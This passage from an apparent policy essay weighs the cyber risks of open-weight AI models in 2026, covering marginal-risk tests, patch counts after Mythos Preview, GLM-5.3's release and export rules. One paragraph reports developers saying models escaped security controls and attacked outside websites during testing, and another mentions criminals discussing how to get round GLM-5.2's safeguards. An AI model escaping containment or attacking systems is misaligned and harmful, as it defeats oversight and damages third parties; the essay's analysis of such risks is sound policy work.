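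Events in 2026 support part of this. The government's unpublished role in choosing who got new models early is the kind of power Howard feared. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

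Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Giving both the same model at the same time therefore helps the gang first. Project Glasswing also showed that a developer can equip many defenders without publishing anything, though independent researchers found it hard to qualify for access. Howard's preference for punishing harmful uses is least convincing for anonymous attackers abroad, whom no court can reach.

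Later events have also weakened Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic and OpenAI both said in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. A developer has to run a model to test it, so development carries some risk before any customer has access.

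More recent defenders of openness focus less on who holds power inside companies and more on competition between countries. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in America would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most universities, start-ups and governments cannot afford to train a leading model, so they will build on whichever open one is available. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* holds that the greater risk at present is to innovation and liberty, if the government favours closed models. These are good reasons for an American government not to act alone, but they do not show that publishing a model with strong hacking skills is safe, and they are weaker if China restricts its own developers.

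### How much risk an open model adds

Other researchers try to settle the matter case by case. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should show an open model's marginal risk:

added risk = expected harm if the model is published − expected harm from the tools people already have

Evaluators who use this test must name a specific threat and establish how much of it already exists and how good the defences are before asking what the model changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of open models had skipped some of these steps. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied a similar test and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government watch for changes.

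The evidence of misuse has grown since then. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. These reports show that criminals want the models, but not that the models add risk, because the hackers might have done as much damage with older software or a stolen account on a closed service. To measure the added risk, a researcher would have to compare similar attackers with and without the model, as the laboratory trial with novices did for biology.

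Even when the evidence is good, a test that compares each new model with the last published one can let the total risk climb, because each model can pass by being only slightly more dangerous. Suppose a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 10 per cent to expected harm. Five releases that each add 10 per cent would raise expected harm by 61 per cent without breaking the rule. Regulators could avoid this by comparing every release with the tools available on a fixed date, and moving that date forward only when defences have improved.

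Critics of open models make the opposite mistake if they compare using a new model with having no AI at all, when people can already get similar help elsewhere, as Anthropic argued in the dispute over Fable 5.

### A buffer in practice, April to October 2026

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 began an adaptation buffer that we can partly follow through published counts of security fixes. The best documented case is Mozilla's Firefox web browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April after it got access to the model, about 14 times its average of about 30 a month over the previous 14 months.

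Mythos Preview may not deserve all the credit, because Mozilla also made an unusual effort that month. Anthropic reported that a weaker model, Opus 4.6, had already found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. That was almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a broader spike in published software flaws after Mythos, which Epoch AI interpreted as a sign that AI was finding them at scale.

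| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Selected defenders get Mythos Preview; Mozilla fixes 423 flaws |
| June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, roughly level with closed models of February on short hacking tasks |
| August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| October | Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. The company also warned organisations about flaws in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. Even a short delay can be worthwhile before an irreversible step such as releasing a model's weights. If open release is worth $20 million a week to users, a two-week delay costs them $40 million. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests reveal a problem that would otherwise do $2 billion of harm,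 and the company would act on it, the delay saves an expected $100 million.

The buffer had probably not quite ended by October. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even counting back from October gives March or April, so GLM-5.3 had at most just caught up. But an open model can be dangerous without matching Mythos Preview at everything. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

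Given that finding, defenders need the time more for getting repairs installed than for finding flaws. Attackers can learn from each repair where a flaw was, so a company that fixes flaws faster also gives attackers more flaws to exploit until its customers install the updates. Browsers usually update themselves, but many hospitals and factories install updates by hand, if at all. In *a year to fix security*, written after Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, the programmer jyn argued that restricted programmes such as Glasswing were running out of time, and that the hard part left for the whole industry was getting repairs into use.

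The published totals support this. Project Glasswing had led to about 9,300 patches after roughly six months, or about 1,550 a month. At that pace, repairing the 33,000 serious flaws would take about 21 months, three times the longest current estimate of the lag. The true pace may be higher, because companies do not publish every repair, and it may increase as they get used to the work.

### Rules on publishing weights

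American law does not specifically restrict the publication of model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that an export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but excluded any weights a developer had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of new models, which reportedly also exempts open ones. The EU's AI Act exempts openly released general-purpose models from some paperwork unless they count as a systemic risk.

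The American exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because officials can correct a mistake about a closed model after its release but can't recall published weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export rules can help only at the right points in the supply chain, since developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Any rule that stops a developer from publishing would raise the free-speech questions that the encryption cases left open, and Vagle's advice to include protections from the start applies here most of all.

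The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress grant American developers the exemption from competition law that they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The think tank admits that the range of models good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish may be narrow. With a lag of only a few months, that range could disappear for hacking, because a model that competes with the best Chinese ones may be too dangerous to publish.

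China may have more influence than the United States over how long restrictions last, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the measures under discussion covered both open-weight and closed models.

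Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' hacking skills while improving their defensive skills. Removing a skill is better targeted than withholding a model, because people who want the model for translation or medical research lose nothing. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, calls the method a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but says nothing can eliminate the risk.

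If the ban becomes law and companies obey it, the lag in hacking skills could grow well beyond seven months without any new American rule. The ban would not affect GLM-5.3, which people around the world have already downloaded.
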